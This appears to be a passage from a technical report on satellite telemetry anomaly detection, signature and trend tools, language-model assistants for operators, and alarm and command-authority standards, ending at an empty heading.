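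Retraining could also hide a fault without anyone mislabelling it. Every week, the one-year model drops its oldest week of training data and adds a new one. Schlag and colleagues designed the model this way to adapt to domain shift, which rarely needs urgent attention.

But if a failing bearing warms by 0.1 °C a week, it is about 10 °C hotter after two years, and by then neither model contains data from when it was healthy. The most recent readings in the one-year model are only slightly cooler than today's. A drift this slow might never trigger a detection, although an engineer who plotted the temperature over the whole mission would see it at once.

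The protections work better against sudden faults. ATHMoS leaves high-priority detections out of its training data, so if a reading jumps and stays wrong, the models shouldn't learn the new level. The detections should continue until the readings recover or an engineer relabels them.

ATHMoS has the trend category for changes at an intermediate speed. *The GSOC satellite telemetry analysis framework* (Schlag, Dauth and Braun, 2019) describes the system as designed to detect slowly varying trends as well as outliers. In an example from the 2023 paper, an onboard temperature goes from nominal to trending to high priority, which gives an engineer time to investigate before it becomes urgent.

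Helmsauer and colleagues mention excluding high-priority detections from retraining, but they don't mention trends. If data with a trend enter the one-year model, it will gradually learn the new level, and the trend warning could stop before anyone has investigated. Tests with artificial drifts would show how soon that happens. DLR is adding a tool to ViDA that lets engineers define signatures and follow long-term trends, and may suit very slow changes better.

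### "All relevant anomalies"

Helmsauer and colleagues reported in May 2025 that ATHMoS had detected all relevant anomalies in the period they analysed. The December poster repeats the claim, with a footnote saying that "there was one" relevant anomaly.

Finding one anomaly out of one is a good result, but a detector that misses half of all anomalies would do as well half the time. The count also leaves out any fault that both ATHMoS and the engineers missed. The poster doesn't identify the anomaly or say whether ATHMoS found it before either the limit checks or the engineers did.

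With so few anomalies, the engineers' experience depends almost entirely on the false detections, and the developers don't report how often these occur in operation. If there were one a week for three years, the engineers would see about 156 false detections for the single anomaly, a predictive value of 0.6%. That might be acceptable, since one item a week takes little time to read, but ten a day would add much more work.

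Neither Helmsauer nor Del Moro and their colleagues report how much time ATHMoS saves or how long an engineer takes to review a detection. The published evidence comes from DLR's own staff, and no outside group appears to have assessed the system. The centre may already have much of the data needed for a first estimate of how many detections were unnecessary, because ViDA stores detections with the engineers' labels. The share relabelled as nominal would give a rough figure, though it would miss any detections that engineers ignored without relabelling.

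There is better evidence that engineers value the system. *Bringing a Machine Learning Based Novelty Detection Software Tool* (Schefels, Schlag and colleagues, 2023) says that the centre developed the research software into an operational tool after its value for daily work became clear. By May 2025, ViDA served nine satellites on five missions, though not all of them used ATHMoS. By December, the centre was also using the detector operationally on the two GRACE Follow-On satellites and planned to extend it to all its missions. This shows that people wanted a tool that engineers could easily ignore, but it doesn't show that they make better decisions with it.

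### Moving the detector on board

DLR plans to try a real-time version of ATHMoS on CAPTn-1, a small satellite made up of 12 ten-centimetre cubes. The satellite will also test a new onboard computer called ScOSA, according to DLR's *From forest fire monitors to protecting our energy systems*. In *A CAPTn-1 unit*, DLR expects the satellite to launch in 2026 and spend about two years in orbit. The December 2025 poster puts the ATHMoS demonstration in 2026 or 2027.

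DLR's related *Stellar Apps* project plans to test seven onboard applications during the satellite's second year. It is developing ways to isolate each application so that a failure can't endanger the others or the spacecraft. The project description doesn't name the seven applications, so it is unclear whether ATHMoS is among them.

The control centre also operates ATHENE-1, a small satellite launched in 2026, and plans to use it to try out more automated ways of working, according to DLR's *Satellit ATHENE-1* (2026).

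An onboard detector could notify engineers while something was happening instead of the next day. In an early ground test, the software calculated each score in a fraction of a second, but the persistence rule would delay high-priority flags. If something happened at 10:40, the last of the three windows containing it would end at noon, so the flag would come 80 minutes later. For live warnings, the developers would have to shorten the windows or accept flags based on less evidence, then recheck how many false detections the engineers receive.

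## ESA: operator-written signatures, automatic trend reports and a text assistant

The signature and trend tool that DLR is adding to ViDA comes from a European Space Agency (ESA) project, and ESA also plans to use it at its operations centre in Darmstadt. Operators describe a behaviour they already understand once, and the tool searches for it in all later telemetry. DLR's detector, by contrast, looks for anything unfamiliar and leaves the engineers to explain it.

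The project, AISHGO (AI for Automation of Satellite Health Monitoring and Ground Operations), is part of a roadmap that ESA drew up in 2021 to help the centre operate twice as many missions by 2030. The roadmap, described in *Artificial Intelligence for mission operations automation roadmap* (De Canio, Ntagiou and colleagues, 2025), lists 14 uses for AI, and by 2025 ESA and its industrial partners had developed software for nine of them. AISHGO produced two tools. SMAI gives flight control teams signatures and long-term trends, while AIIA helps the engineers who look after ground stations to investigate incidents and plan maintenance.

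Policella and colleagues describe in detail how both tools worked in May 2025 but give almost no figures on the tools' performance.

### Writing a signature

Policella and colleagues regard first-time anomalies as the exception. More often, flight control teams confirm that operations went as planned or look for new occurrences of an anomaly they have already diagnosed. Signatures are meant to automate much of this checking.

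An operator builds a signature by dragging commands, telemetry conditions or onboard events (messages the spacecraft generates when something happens) onto the screen. The operator specifies whether each item should or should not occur. One item, the "ruling indicator", sets the reference time, and the operator places the others before or after it.

In the project's example, the signature looks for an event that occurred without a particular command being sent. This combination shows that a piece of onboard equipment has reconfigured itself without instruction from the flight control team.

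Suppose a unit normally reports switching to its backup within 20 seconds of the command. The operator makes the switching event the ruling indicator and requires that no switch command occurred in the 60 seconds before it. If the command came at 14:03:05 and the event at 14:03:20, the signature doesn't match. If no command was sent in those 60 seconds, the signature matches and someone should find out why the unit switched.

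If that window were ten seconds long, it would leave out the command at 14:03:05 and produce a false alert. A one-hour window could hide a real anomaly. If the team had switched the unit at 13:30 and it switched again by itself at 14:03, the earlier command would still fall inside the window.

The records also have to be complete. If the telemetry arrives before the command log, every commanded switch will look uncommanded, so SMAI considers whether the data are complete when it looks for matches. The log must also show when the spacecraft executed each command, since teams often load commands hours in advance. When Del Moro and colleagues imported old commands into ViDA, they paired each one with the spacecraft's acknowledgement, partly by execution time.

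#### Matching a shape

Some behaviour, such as a current that rises slowly and then collapses, is hard to describe with a range of values. An operator who wants to find every occurrence can give SMAI an example, and it searches for similar stretches of data, including similar relationships between several parameters.

For patterns of fixed length, SMAI uses the MASS algorithm, which slides the example along the telemetry and calculates a distance at each position. MASS usually rescales both stretches first, so it compares their shapes and ignores their levels. A rise of 0.1 A could then match a rise of 1 A. SMAI runs further statistical tests on the candidates, including one that compares how their values are distributed. If the behaviour can vary in duration, another method stretches or compresses the data to line them up.

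For parameters that switch between named states, the software turns the sequence into text and counts the edits needed to change one sequence into another. If O, S and N stand for off, standby and on, OSN and OSSN differ by one edit. In each case, somebody has to decide how close a match must be. SMAI suggests thresholds, but a strict one will miss variants of the anomaly and a loose one will include unrelated behaviour.

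### Testing and sharing a signature

The operator can run a finished signature on past data to see when it would have matched. Suppose the anomaly reports list four uncommanded switches in five years, and the signature matches three of them and nine other events. The missed switch suggests that the window or some other condition is wrong. The nine extra matches may be commanded switches that are absent from the log, or they may be real anomalies that nobody reported. The second explanation is realistic because, according to the ESA benchmark paper, anomaly reports often leave out well-known anomalies.

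This test is weak when the anomaly is rare. A signature based on a single known case will find that case, but that is little evidence of how many variations the signature would miss.

Users can keep a signature private while experimenting, then publish it to a shared library for colleagues once it seems mature. If a user turns on monitoring, SMAI checks new data as they arrive from the spacecraft. Users choose which matches to hear about, and SMAI notifies them by email and in the tool. Dashboards show how often each signature has matched, and the team can use the statistics, histograms or heat maps in its reports.

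Sharing a signature saves colleagues from writing it again, but they may not know what its author assumed. A signature named "uncommanded switch" could mislead them if its window is too long, much as the outdated name of a command sequence misled SOHO's team. Personal notifications carry another risk, because each team member may assume somebody else has subscribed. Policella and colleagues don't describe a review of signatures before publication or a named owner for each one, either of which would help.

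### Why signatures can't replace a novelty detector

When a signature matches, the operator knows what the software found, because a person wrote the description. A signature can also exclude commanded resets and other harmless events, so for a known anomaly it should produce far fewer unnecessary alerts than a detector that reacts to anything new.

But operators can only write signatures for behaviour they anticipate. Nobody had foreseen the star-tracker restarts on the CNES satellite, so nobody would have written a signature for them.

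A more general signature, matching any uncommanded restart on any unit, would have caught the star tracker's restart. Signatures can therefore find anomalies with unknown causes, but only if someone has described the symptom in advance. They would miss a temperature that rises and falls slightly too fast if nobody had described that pattern.

If a team has 200 signatures and none matches, it knows only that those 200 things didn't happen. An operator could easily take the empty list to mean that the spacecraft is healthy, especially if the library has long caught every recurrence of known faults. In laboratory studies, participants tended to overlook what a dependable aid missed, but nobody appears to have tested whether operators who use signatures do the same.

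SMAI can also use the matches to suggest other parameters to examine. It trains a classifier to distinguish the periods just before matches from unrelated periods, then ranks the parameters that helped most. A highly ranked parameter could point an engineer to a cause, but its link to the matches could also be a coincidence. If all the matches happened during one summer, many of the spacecraft's temperatures would distinguish them from the rest of the year, whether or not heat had anything to do with the fault.

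### Automatic trend reports

Slow changes need a different method. Flight control teams have physical models of how some parts age, such as batteries and solar panels, but these don't cover everything a mission needs to know. To follow other parameters over several years, an engineer has to plot each one, judge whether its trend has changed, and write up the result.

SMAI's trend function is meant to automate this. The software reduces a parameter to a series of statistics, such as daily means, and fits a model that can include a straight line and seasonal cycles. It then tests whether new data still follow the model.

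The test, known as KPSS after the initials of its inventors, works on the residuals, which are the differences between the data and the model. If the model fits, the residuals scatter around zero. If the trend has changed, they tend to stay on one side for a long time. The test adds up the residuals one at a time, which gives a running total *S* after each of the *T* residuals, and calculates

KPSS = (*S*₁² + *S*₂² + … + *S*ₜ²) / (*T*²σ²),

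where the last term in the sum is the total after all *T* residuals, and σ² is their variance, adjusted for any correlation between neighbouring ones.

A parameter that should stay constant might have eight daily residuals that alternate between +1 and −1. The running total then alternates between 1 and 0, the squares of its values add up to 4, and the result (leaving out the adjustment) is 4/64, or about 0.06. If the first four residuals are −1 and the last four are +1, the average and scatter are the same, but the running total falls to −4 before it returns to zero. The squares then add up to 44 and the result is about 0.69, eleven times as high. A real series would be much longer, but the test would detect a step in the same way.

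When the deviation is significant, the software updates the model or ends that segment and starts a new one. The dashboard shows where each trend broke, and the engineer can open a plot to investigate.

#### A stable trend can still be bad news

After a break, the software compares new data with the new trend, so an engineer who misses the first warning of a steady decline may not get another, as with DLR's retrained models. A decline that was already under way when monitoring began might never produce a break. The report therefore has to include the slope of each trend as well as the dates of the breaks.

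Forecasts have a similar weakness. SMAI is meant to include them, and De Canio, Semola and De Caro (2025), in *Advancing spacecraft health monitoring and control with AI through continual learning*, tested how much history a forecasting network should learn from. They used one mission from the ESA benchmark, trained on the first three weeks of each month and predicted the last week. The mean squared errors were:

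| Training data | 5 parameters | 42 parameters | 56 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All history so far | 0.102 | 0.298 | 0.277 |
| Current month only | 0.390 | 1.185 | 0.843 |
| Current month and a sample of older data | 0.092 | 0.297 | 0.328 |

Discarding the history made the error three to four times as large, and keeping a sample of it avoided most of that increase, which is a good argument against training only on the latest month. But an accurate forecast can hide a decline, because a network trained on a falling voltage will correctly predict a lower one. To see how far the voltage has fallen, an engineer would have to compare today's reading with a forecast from a year ago.

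#### How a report could hide a failing battery

Policella and colleagues plan to use signatures to exclude periods such as manoeuvres and eclipses from the trends. They also want to calculate some trends only when a unit is in a particular mode. Neither function existed in May 2025, when the team was still integrating trend monitoring into SMAI. Both make sense because a manoeuvre can shift a monthly average for reasons unrelated to ageing, but a wrong exclusion can remove the evidence of a fault.

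A hypothetical satellite orbits the Earth every 100 minutes and spends 35 of them in the Earth's shadow. In sunlight, its battery stays at 33.0 V. In shadow, the voltage falls steadily to 30.0 V, then recovers almost at once when the Sun returns. Over the next 12 months the battery ages, and the lowest voltage drops to 28.8 V. If it reaches 28.0 V, the satellite will start switching off equipment.

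| What the report plots | At the start | After 12 months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest voltage in each orbit | 30.00 V | 28.80 V | −1.20 V |
| Average over each orbit | 32.48 V | 32.27 V | −0.21 V |
| Average without eclipses | 33.00 V | 33.00 V | None |

At this rate, the team has eight months before the satellite begins to shut equipment down. The decline is obvious in the lowest voltage. Averaging over the whole orbit hides more than four-fifths of it, because the battery is fully charged for most of that time. A busy reader could easily miss the remaining 0.21 V on a plot that runs from 28 to 34 V. If eclipses are excluded, the plot shows no decline.

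Excluding eclipses makes sense for a solar panel's temperature, which drops sharply in every eclipse whether or not the panel is ageing. An engineer might write the exclusion for the panel and then mistakenly apply it to the whole power subsystem.

A signature can exclude more data as the fault worsens. Suppose it is written to treat any battery voltage below 32 V as an eclipse. The ageing battery drops below 32 V sooner, so the excluded share of each orbit rises from 23% to 27%. The average of the remaining data then rises slightly, from 32.92 to 32.94 V, and the battery seems to be improving.

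A reader can only notice such a mistake if the report gives the statistic and the averaging period, marks the excluded readings and the reasons for excluding them, and shows how the excluded share has changed. Plotting the excluded readings in grey, as EUMETSAT has tried, would be better still because it would make the falling minimum visible. A line at 28.0 V would show how much margin is left. The report should also record when anyone changes an exclusion, so that readers don't mistake a sudden flattening of the trend for a real improvement.

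### An assistant for ground-station incidents

AIIA works mainly with text. ESA's ground-station engineers receive a daily log of incidents by email, and how soon someone looks at a serious one can depend on shifts and time zones. Their knowledge of earlier incidents is scattered across emails, chats, documents and several systems. Experts at the weekly review often investigate the difficult cases again.

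The new tool keeps one record for each investigation. It also includes an assistant called Engi, which uses a small version of Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta. Engi is meant to resemble a colleague who knows about every past investigation.

Software first splits incident logs, anomaly reports, station journals, emails and chats into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When an engineer asks a question, Engi chooses which collection to search and narrows the search, for example by date or ground station. It retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the question, discards any that are irrelevant, and passes the rest to the language model, which writes an answer. A second model checks whether the retrieved passages support that answer. A third condenses the conversation so that the engineer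 can ask follow-up questions.

The check exists because language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state things their sources don't support. It should catch an invented repair or date, but it can't catch an error in the sources. If a 2022 report blamed a lost signal on heavy rain when the real cause was a loose connector, and nobody corrected it, Engi could cite that report and suggest rain for a similar loss today. The second model would correctly confirm that the report supports the answer.

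ESA's records make such errors plausible. Engineers assign each incident to a category and sometimes change it later, but there was no official record of why. Engi also draws on the emails and chats that engineers exchange during an investigation, which will include early guesses. Those messages and the prompts to Engi become material for future investigations. If Engi's answers are stored too, Engi could later draw on a wrong answer as evidence for the same conclusion.

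#### Users wanted to see the earlier cases

From the first prototype, the engineers were "quite adamant" that they wanted a list of similar incidents and a heat map of how those incidents cluster, so they could check their own conclusions against earlier cases without searching through hundreds or thousands of them. The developers responded by keeping the list on display throughout an investigation.

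This gives the engineer something to check besides a fluent paragraph. Someone who opens the 2022 report might remember that it didn't rain that day. The software still chooses which incidents to list, though, and incidents may resemble each other in symptoms, causes or repairs. The list might omit an earlier case with the same cause but different symptoms, and the engineer would have no reason to look for it.

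AIIA also suggests a category for each new incident. One method takes a vote among the most similar past incidents. If six of the ten closest cases were antenna faults, AIIA suggests that category for the new one. A cause that has occurred only twice before would nearly always be outvoted. In the other method, a language model compares the candidate categories with the description of the incident and related cases. Policella and colleagues consider this method more flexible and easier to interpret.

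To test the assistant, the developers built a standard set of questions with annotated source documents. They ask each question several times because a language model's answers can vary. They haven't published the scores. In May 2025, they were still trying to reduce hallucinations, and engineers at the ESA and German centres were testing the answers.

#### A week's warning from the station clocks

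The AISHGO paper reports one result, on the atomic clocks at ESA's deep-space stations, which a few experts check by hand for small drifts. The developers used five years of data from two stations, in Spain and Argentina. They tried autoencoders and other methods, but too little of the data was normal enough to learn from. They settled on forecasts of the timing error, alerts for broken trends, and checks against the clocks' specifications.

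On past data, this combination found several known problems and one that the clock team hadn't noticed at the time. It found them about a week early on average, which could be enough time to plan a repair. But this was another replay, and Policella and colleagues don't give the number of problems or false alarms.

#### Assistants for flight control teams

OCAI, the most widely used of ESA's other text tools for spacecraft operators, searches and links information from many separate systems. According to an undated ESA roadmap page, six missions used it and it couldn't yet answer questions. De Canio and colleagues report that by May 2025 more than half of the centre's missions had adopted it and it accepted short queries in ordinary language. The roadmap page also describes a language-model assistant, used by only two missions, that helps flight control teams find the cause of an anomaly.

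### SpaceHMchat: a conversational assistant on a test rig

Researchers in China have published many more figures for a similar assistant, SpaceHMchat. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it guides a user through a fault in a satellite's power system. It identifies what the power system is doing, runs a detector, names the fault and suggests what to do. It is meant to let junior staff handle routine cases in conversation, so that a few experts can support a very large fleet.

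The researchers tested it on a ground rig that reproduces a low-orbit satellite's power system, with 33 sensors and 17 types of fault. Most of the figures come from 50 randomly chosen tasks, but the score for naming faults is from a larger test.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the operating condition | 50 of 50 correct |
| Run the detection software | 49 of 50 at the first attempt, all 50 after a retry |
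| Name the fault | 89.43% of more than 85,000 samples correct |
| Cite documents that exist and can be found | 939 of 965 citations |

The perfect score for the operating condition shows only that the model can reliably follow a decision tree that engineers wrote and put in its instructions. It doesn't show what happens when a reading is wrong. In the first step, the model checks whether the solar panel's voltage is above 1 V, which means that the satellite is in sunlight. If a dead sensor showed 0 V, the model would follow the step correctly and conclude that the satellite was in shadow, even if it was in sunlight. A later step in the published example checks that the voltage is between 0 and 32 V, and the dead sensor's reading would pass that check too.

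The score for running the software measures whether the request worked. Di and colleagues exclude the number of anomalies detected from this score because it depends on the algorithm the user chooses.

About one fault in ten is misidentified, which affects the advice that follows. In the published example, the user tells the assistant which fault has occurred and asks for causes and remedies. If the user names the wrong fault, the assistant could cite only genuine documents and still give advice for a different problem.

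Checking the citations also takes work. Each task had about 19, and an engineer who opened every document would lose much of the time the assistant had saved. The score measures whether each document could be found, not whether it supports the statement. Di and colleagues attribute the 26 failures to lost references and say the content itself was in the knowledge base.

The researchers say the assistant saves more than half of the work on complex tasks. It can find likely causes, assess the risk and suggest maintenance, and each of these tasks takes it about two minutes, while they say an expert would need more than 30. They don't describe how they measured the expert's time or the reduction in work, and they report no trial with operators. They insist that people keep control and responsibility, though they imagine later systems that would send repair commands themselves.

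### Other prototypes from 2026

*Toward Trainable AI Agents for Satellite Operations*, a conference paper from August 2026, presents COMET, an assistant that only gives advice. In tests on simulated telemetry, COMET found most of the artificial anomalies, and an engineer can trace each of its explanations to the telemetry and documents it used. Its developers tuned it to miss as few anomalies as possible, whereas the operators who helped design the ESA benchmark put more weight on avoiding false alarms. A team that adopted COMET might therefore have more explanations to read than it wanted.

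The only source on the Aerospace Corporation's prototype is an announcement, *Aerospace and Google Public Sector Collaborate to Modernize Satellite Anomaly Resolution* (2026). The corporation, an American non-profit that advises the government on space systems, developed the tool with Google for fleets of hundreds or thousands of satellites. On-call engineers currently move between separate screens for the satellite, its payload and the ground network, and lose minutes working out whether an alarm is real. The tool would combine the data from these screens, detect unusual behaviour and suggest causes.

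The company's example is a momentum wheel (a spinning wheel that helps keep a satellite steady) that oscillates only when a certain payload is on. Separate limit checks on the wheel and the payload could easily miss this pattern, so it is a good example of what such a tool might add. The announcement contains no test results and no report of the tool finding such a wheel on a real satellite. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations* calls the tool an early demonstration and reports that operators would still evaluate the recommendations and decide how to respond.

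### What ESA counts as success

The AISHGO team set out in advance how it would judge signatures and trends:

| Measure | Signatures | Trends |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | On checks, anomaly work and reports | On finding trends and writing long-term reports |
| Immediate benefit | How much automation the tool adds at once | |
| Flexibility | Whether it suits a wider set of situations | Whether more frequent or on-demand reports give better results |
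| Consistency | | Whether automatic reports and trend detection are more consistent |
| Adoption | Whether many people could use it | How many people produce and read the analyses, and whether other missions could use them |
| Value of adding AI | How much potential users see in it | |
| Follow-up work | Whether it improves the daily work of operators and managers | |
| Ease of use | Whether people learn it quickly | Whether people learn it quickly |

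These are sensible measures for a tool that people can choose to ignore. They don't include how many anomalies the team misses, how many matches are unnecessary, or whether engineers check the telemetry less once they have the tool. The team doesn't define better follow-up work or "better results" in those terms, though either could arguably cover some of this.

The report on the imaginary battery would do well on most of these measures, even though it would leave out the same eclipses every month. It would take no time to produce, and it would be easy to read and perfectly consistent. Engineers on other missions might copy its settings.

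The same project took more care over the station clocks. The team aimed to reduce both false alarms and missed problems, and planned to measure the accuracy of the predictions in "shadow mode", in which the software runs but nobody depends on it until they trust it. Flight control teams could do the same with signatures by comparing the matches with the anomalies they find in other ways. For trends, they could add an artificial decline to old telemetry, generate the usual report, and count how many engineers notice.

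Policella and colleagues report no values for any of the measures in the table. The roadmap paper by De Canio and colleagues, from the same conference, describes SMAI and AIIA as operational beta products at both centres, while Del Moro and colleagues describe SMAI as still being integrated into ViDA. Some functions may have been in use while others were unfinished. Del Moro and colleagues say SMAI was built into software that operators already used because operators at both centres didn't want another application. That should help adoption, but a count of people with access could overstate how many rely on the new functions.

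De Canio and colleagues say that ESA measures the impact of every application it develops and that the benefits so far exceed the original business case. Their figures are for tools other than signatures and trend reports, such as planning software for XMM-Newton that cut the time spent on repetitive tasks to between a third and a seventh of what it had been. ESA doesn't appear to have published measured results for either since then.

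## Alarm standards and rules for who may send a command

The tools at EUMETSAT, DLR and ESA leave engineers to decide what to do about an alert. Their developers relied mostly on experience to set how many alerts an engineer should get. Refineries and power stations have had written guidance on this since the 1990s. Space agencies have written rules too, but the European rules mainly cover what people on the ground must be able to control.

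### Alarm rules in refineries and power stations

Staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before an explosion in 1994, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE. Five years later EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted it into IEC 62682. In the current edition, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC, 2022), "shall" marks a binding requirement and "should" a recommendation. EEMUA 191, which is guidance, is now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024).

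Both standards define an alarm narrowly. *Alarm Management*, by the consultancy exida, explains that an alarm alerts the plant's operator to a problem that needs a timely response. A message to an engineer or a manager isn't an alarm, and neither is a notice that a pump has stopped as planned.

HSE adds that every alarm should have a defined response, and that the operator should have enough time to carry it out before the problem gets worse. On a satellite, that much time can be hard to provide. Suppose a unit fails at 50 °C and a fault makes it warm by 2 °C an hour. The satellite passes over a ground station every six hours, and the team needs three hours to decide what to do. If the temperature crosses its limit just after a pass, the team finds out at the next pass and can't send a command until the one after that, 12 hours after the crossing. By then the unit has warmed by 24 °C, so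 the limit must be below 26 °C. If the unit normally runs at 30 °C, an alert on the ground can't prevent the failure, and the spacecraft has to respond automatically.

Each alarm also has a priority, and the recommended mix is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. Companies are supposed to keep reviewing their alarms. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a British engineering institution, describes how a team reviews the alarms, decides which ones the plant needs and records why. A plant short of time can start with the "bad actors", the few alarms that keep sounding unnecessarily.

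A plant operator can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it, typically for a limited time. Flight control teams could similarly let an exclusion from a trend report, or a "normal" label on a detection, lapse after six months unless an engineer renewed it.

#### How many alarms one person can handle

Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with what plants actually had:

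| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Average per ten minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Peak in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Low, medium and high priority | 80%, 15%, 5% | 25%, 40%, 35% | 25%, 40%, 35% | 25%, 40%, 35% |

The averages for real plants don't quite agree, since 2,000 alarms a day is about 14 every ten minutes, not eight. Both are many times the recommended number. With 35% of alarms marked high priority, the marking also does little to help an operator decide where to start.

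The IChemE Safety Centre sets a target of about one alarm per ten minutes at each operator's console and rates more than two as poor. The magazine Chemical Engineering likewise reports that all three publications give 12 an hour as the most a person can manage over the long term. It adds that the targets come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees, so they are informed judgements rather than experimental results. Some engineers think the debate focuses too much on numbers. Slaugenhaupt argues in *From managing to optimizing alarms* that good alarms depend on choosing the right ones.

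### Why the rate doesn't suit a list of novelties

The target of one alarm per ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. At that rate, alarms take up all the operator's time. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that the figures are for large plants with a central control room and that other industries need to adjust them.

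The entries in a daily list of novelties are not alarms as the standards define them. The list goes to subsystem engineers, many entries describe normal behaviour, and most can wait until the next day. A novelty also can't have a defined response, because nobody foresaw it. A team can only define how to start investigating, for example by looking for a command that would explain the change.

The time each entry takes also varies far more. Suppose an engineer has an hour a day for the list. Nine out of ten detections take five minutes to dismiss, and the tenth takes three hours to investigate. The average is 22.5 minutes, so the engineer can keep up with 2.7 detections a day, about a fiftieth of EEMUA's 144.

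Halving the time for the easy detections would raise that only to about three a day, while halving the number of long investigations would raise it to more than four. A display that helps engineers resolve hard cases faster, such as a list of similar past incidents, may therefore help more than one that lets them dismiss harmless detections faster.

In a refinery, the peak alarm rate matters most, because an operator who gets 200 alarms in ten minutes may miss the one that needs action now. For an engineer reviewing detections, the average rate matters more. Fifty detections on a Monday are tolerable if the engineer can catch up by Friday, but if the average stays above 2.7 a day, the backlog will keep growing and the engineer will eventually close detections unread.

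### What European space standards require

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) is a joint effort of ESA, national space agencies and industry associations. Its standard on operating uncrewed spacecraft, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), also uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several requirements bear on who controls the automation:

| Subject | Operative wording |
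|---|---|
| Switching automation off | "shall be possible for the ground to enable and disable each individual autonomous function" |
| Commands that could permanently damage the mission | "At least two separate command actions shall be used" |
| Leaving safe mode | "shall be undertaken under ground control" |
| Limits for onboard protection | "shall be set to avoid false triggerings, while not compromising mission safety" |
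| Onboard anomaly reports | "shall contain a unique identification of the anomaly", its time and the input data |

A "shall" isn't automatically binding, because each mission selects and adapts its requirements. In the slides *ESA's Operability OIRD and ECSS Standards*, ESA staff complained that missions copied their operability requirements from earlier missions, so the wording came to differ between missions and changes to the ECSS standards weren't carried over well. The 2025 revision drew on a generic set of requirements that ESA had since standardised, which may have reduced these problems.

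The standard covers onboard functions, so it gives ground operators authority over the spacecraft but doesn't specify how they should use it. SOHO's team brought the spacecraft out of safe mode under ground control, as the standard now requires, and nearly lost it. Similarly, the rule about two command actions, typically "arm" and "fire", protects against a stray command but doesn't require two people to agree, so one person can send both.

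In normal modes, a function that the ground has disabled must also stay disabled until the ground turns it back on. This prevents the spacecraft from overriding its operators, but it also means the spacecraft won't re-enable a function that they forgot to turn back on. The standard therefore requires regular telemetry to include the status of every fault-protection function, which someone still has to check.

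Each command packet must identify its source, such as the ground or a particular onboard process, which helps to establish afterwards what happened. But a packet marked "ground" could meet this requirement without showing whether an engineer or a ground program chose the command, so a team that uses such programs would need to record that separately.

The requirements also have each mission set a minimum reaction time, in hours, and its designers may not rely on the ground to respond any faster. If that time is 12 hours, they must design the spacecraft to handle the overheating unit in the earlier example without help from the night shift.

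A separate standard, ECSS's *Ground systems and operations* (2008), covers work on the ground. Its binding annexes include specifications for operations procedures, the operations validation plan, and anomaly reports, according to the contents list of the European edition in Standards.ie's *EN 16603-70:2015* (2015).

ECSS also has a machine-learning handbook, but ECSS handbooks are guidance, so a supplier can ignore one and still meet every requirement. NASA's human-systems standard, NASA-STD-3001, contains binding requirements, but they apply to spacecraft that carry people, not to engineers monitoring robotic satellites.

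### Flight rules, procedures and rehearsals

A flight rule is a decision that a team makes in advance. For example, a team might decide to switch to the spare reaction wheel if friction in the current one stays above a certain value for three days. The engineers can then debate that value for weeks beforehand instead of during a ten-minute pass.

A procedure lists the commands that carry out such a decision and the checks between them. In a course lecture on ground operations, Vallejo notes that teams use procedures for all routine work and every contingency they have foreseen. Teams validate a procedure before relying on it, usually by running it on a simulator. The validation covers only the version they ran, as SOHO's altered command sequence showed.

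A rule also locks in the assumptions of the people who wrote it. During a 1985 shuttle flight, Jenny Howard needed the engine limits on at one moment and off about a minute later. The rule "inhibit the limits if a sensor fails" would, on its own, have been wrong for part of that minute.

Simulations let a team discover such gaps. Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors*, guidance for the offshore oil and gas industry, recommends practising rare and unusual alarms. It also recommends breaking the response into detection, diagnosis, planning and action, and comparing the time these steps take with the time available. A flight control team might find that it detects a fault in seconds and can send the command in two minutes, but needs 50 minutes to diagnose the fault.

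If every alert in a simulation is real, trainees may come to expect the same at work, where most alerts could be false. An instructor could instead run the same wheel scenario three times over several months, once with a real fault, once with a broken sensor, and once with a real fault and no alert. It would be useful to score whether trainees looked at independent data before proposing a command. Trainees probably need the most practice with missing alerts, since Skitka's briefings did not reduce missed events.

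### From an alert to a command

The following invented timetable shows how long people keep control over an ordinary command. In it, a detector has flagged the current in one of a satellite's reaction wheels.

| Time | What happens | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | The alert appears in the daily list | The engineer dismisses it |
| 11:00 | The engineer compares the current with the wheel's speed, its temperature and the command log | A colleague disputes the diagnosis |
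| 15:00 | The team applies the flight rule and decides to use the spare wheel | The head of the team asks for more data |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The engineer fills in the procedure and a second engineer checks it | The second engineer rejects it |
| 22:40 | During a pass, an operator loads the commands, timed for 03:00 | The operator holds them back, or deletes them before the pass ends |
| 22:50 | The pass ends | Nobody can |
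| Wednesday, 03:00 | The satellite switches wheels | Nobody can |
| 07:10 | At the next pass, telemetry shows the result | The operator switches back, if the old wheel still works |

Nobody can stop the switch during the last four hours or more before it happens. If an engineer realises at 23:30 that the current rose because of a planned manoeuvre, the satellite will switch wheels anyway. The team could keep control for longer by making the switch during a pass, sending one command to prepare it, checking the telemetry, and then sending another to carry it out. ECSS requires separate commands like these when a critical command loads data into an onboard register, so that the team can verify the data first. It also requires the ground to be able to switch between main and spare units in both directions, which makes a mistaken switch easier to undo.

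On Planet's SkySats, software can respond to an alert by sending a command within a single pass. People can prevent a wrong response only beforehand, when they write the response or decide whether to enable it.

### When approval becomes a formality

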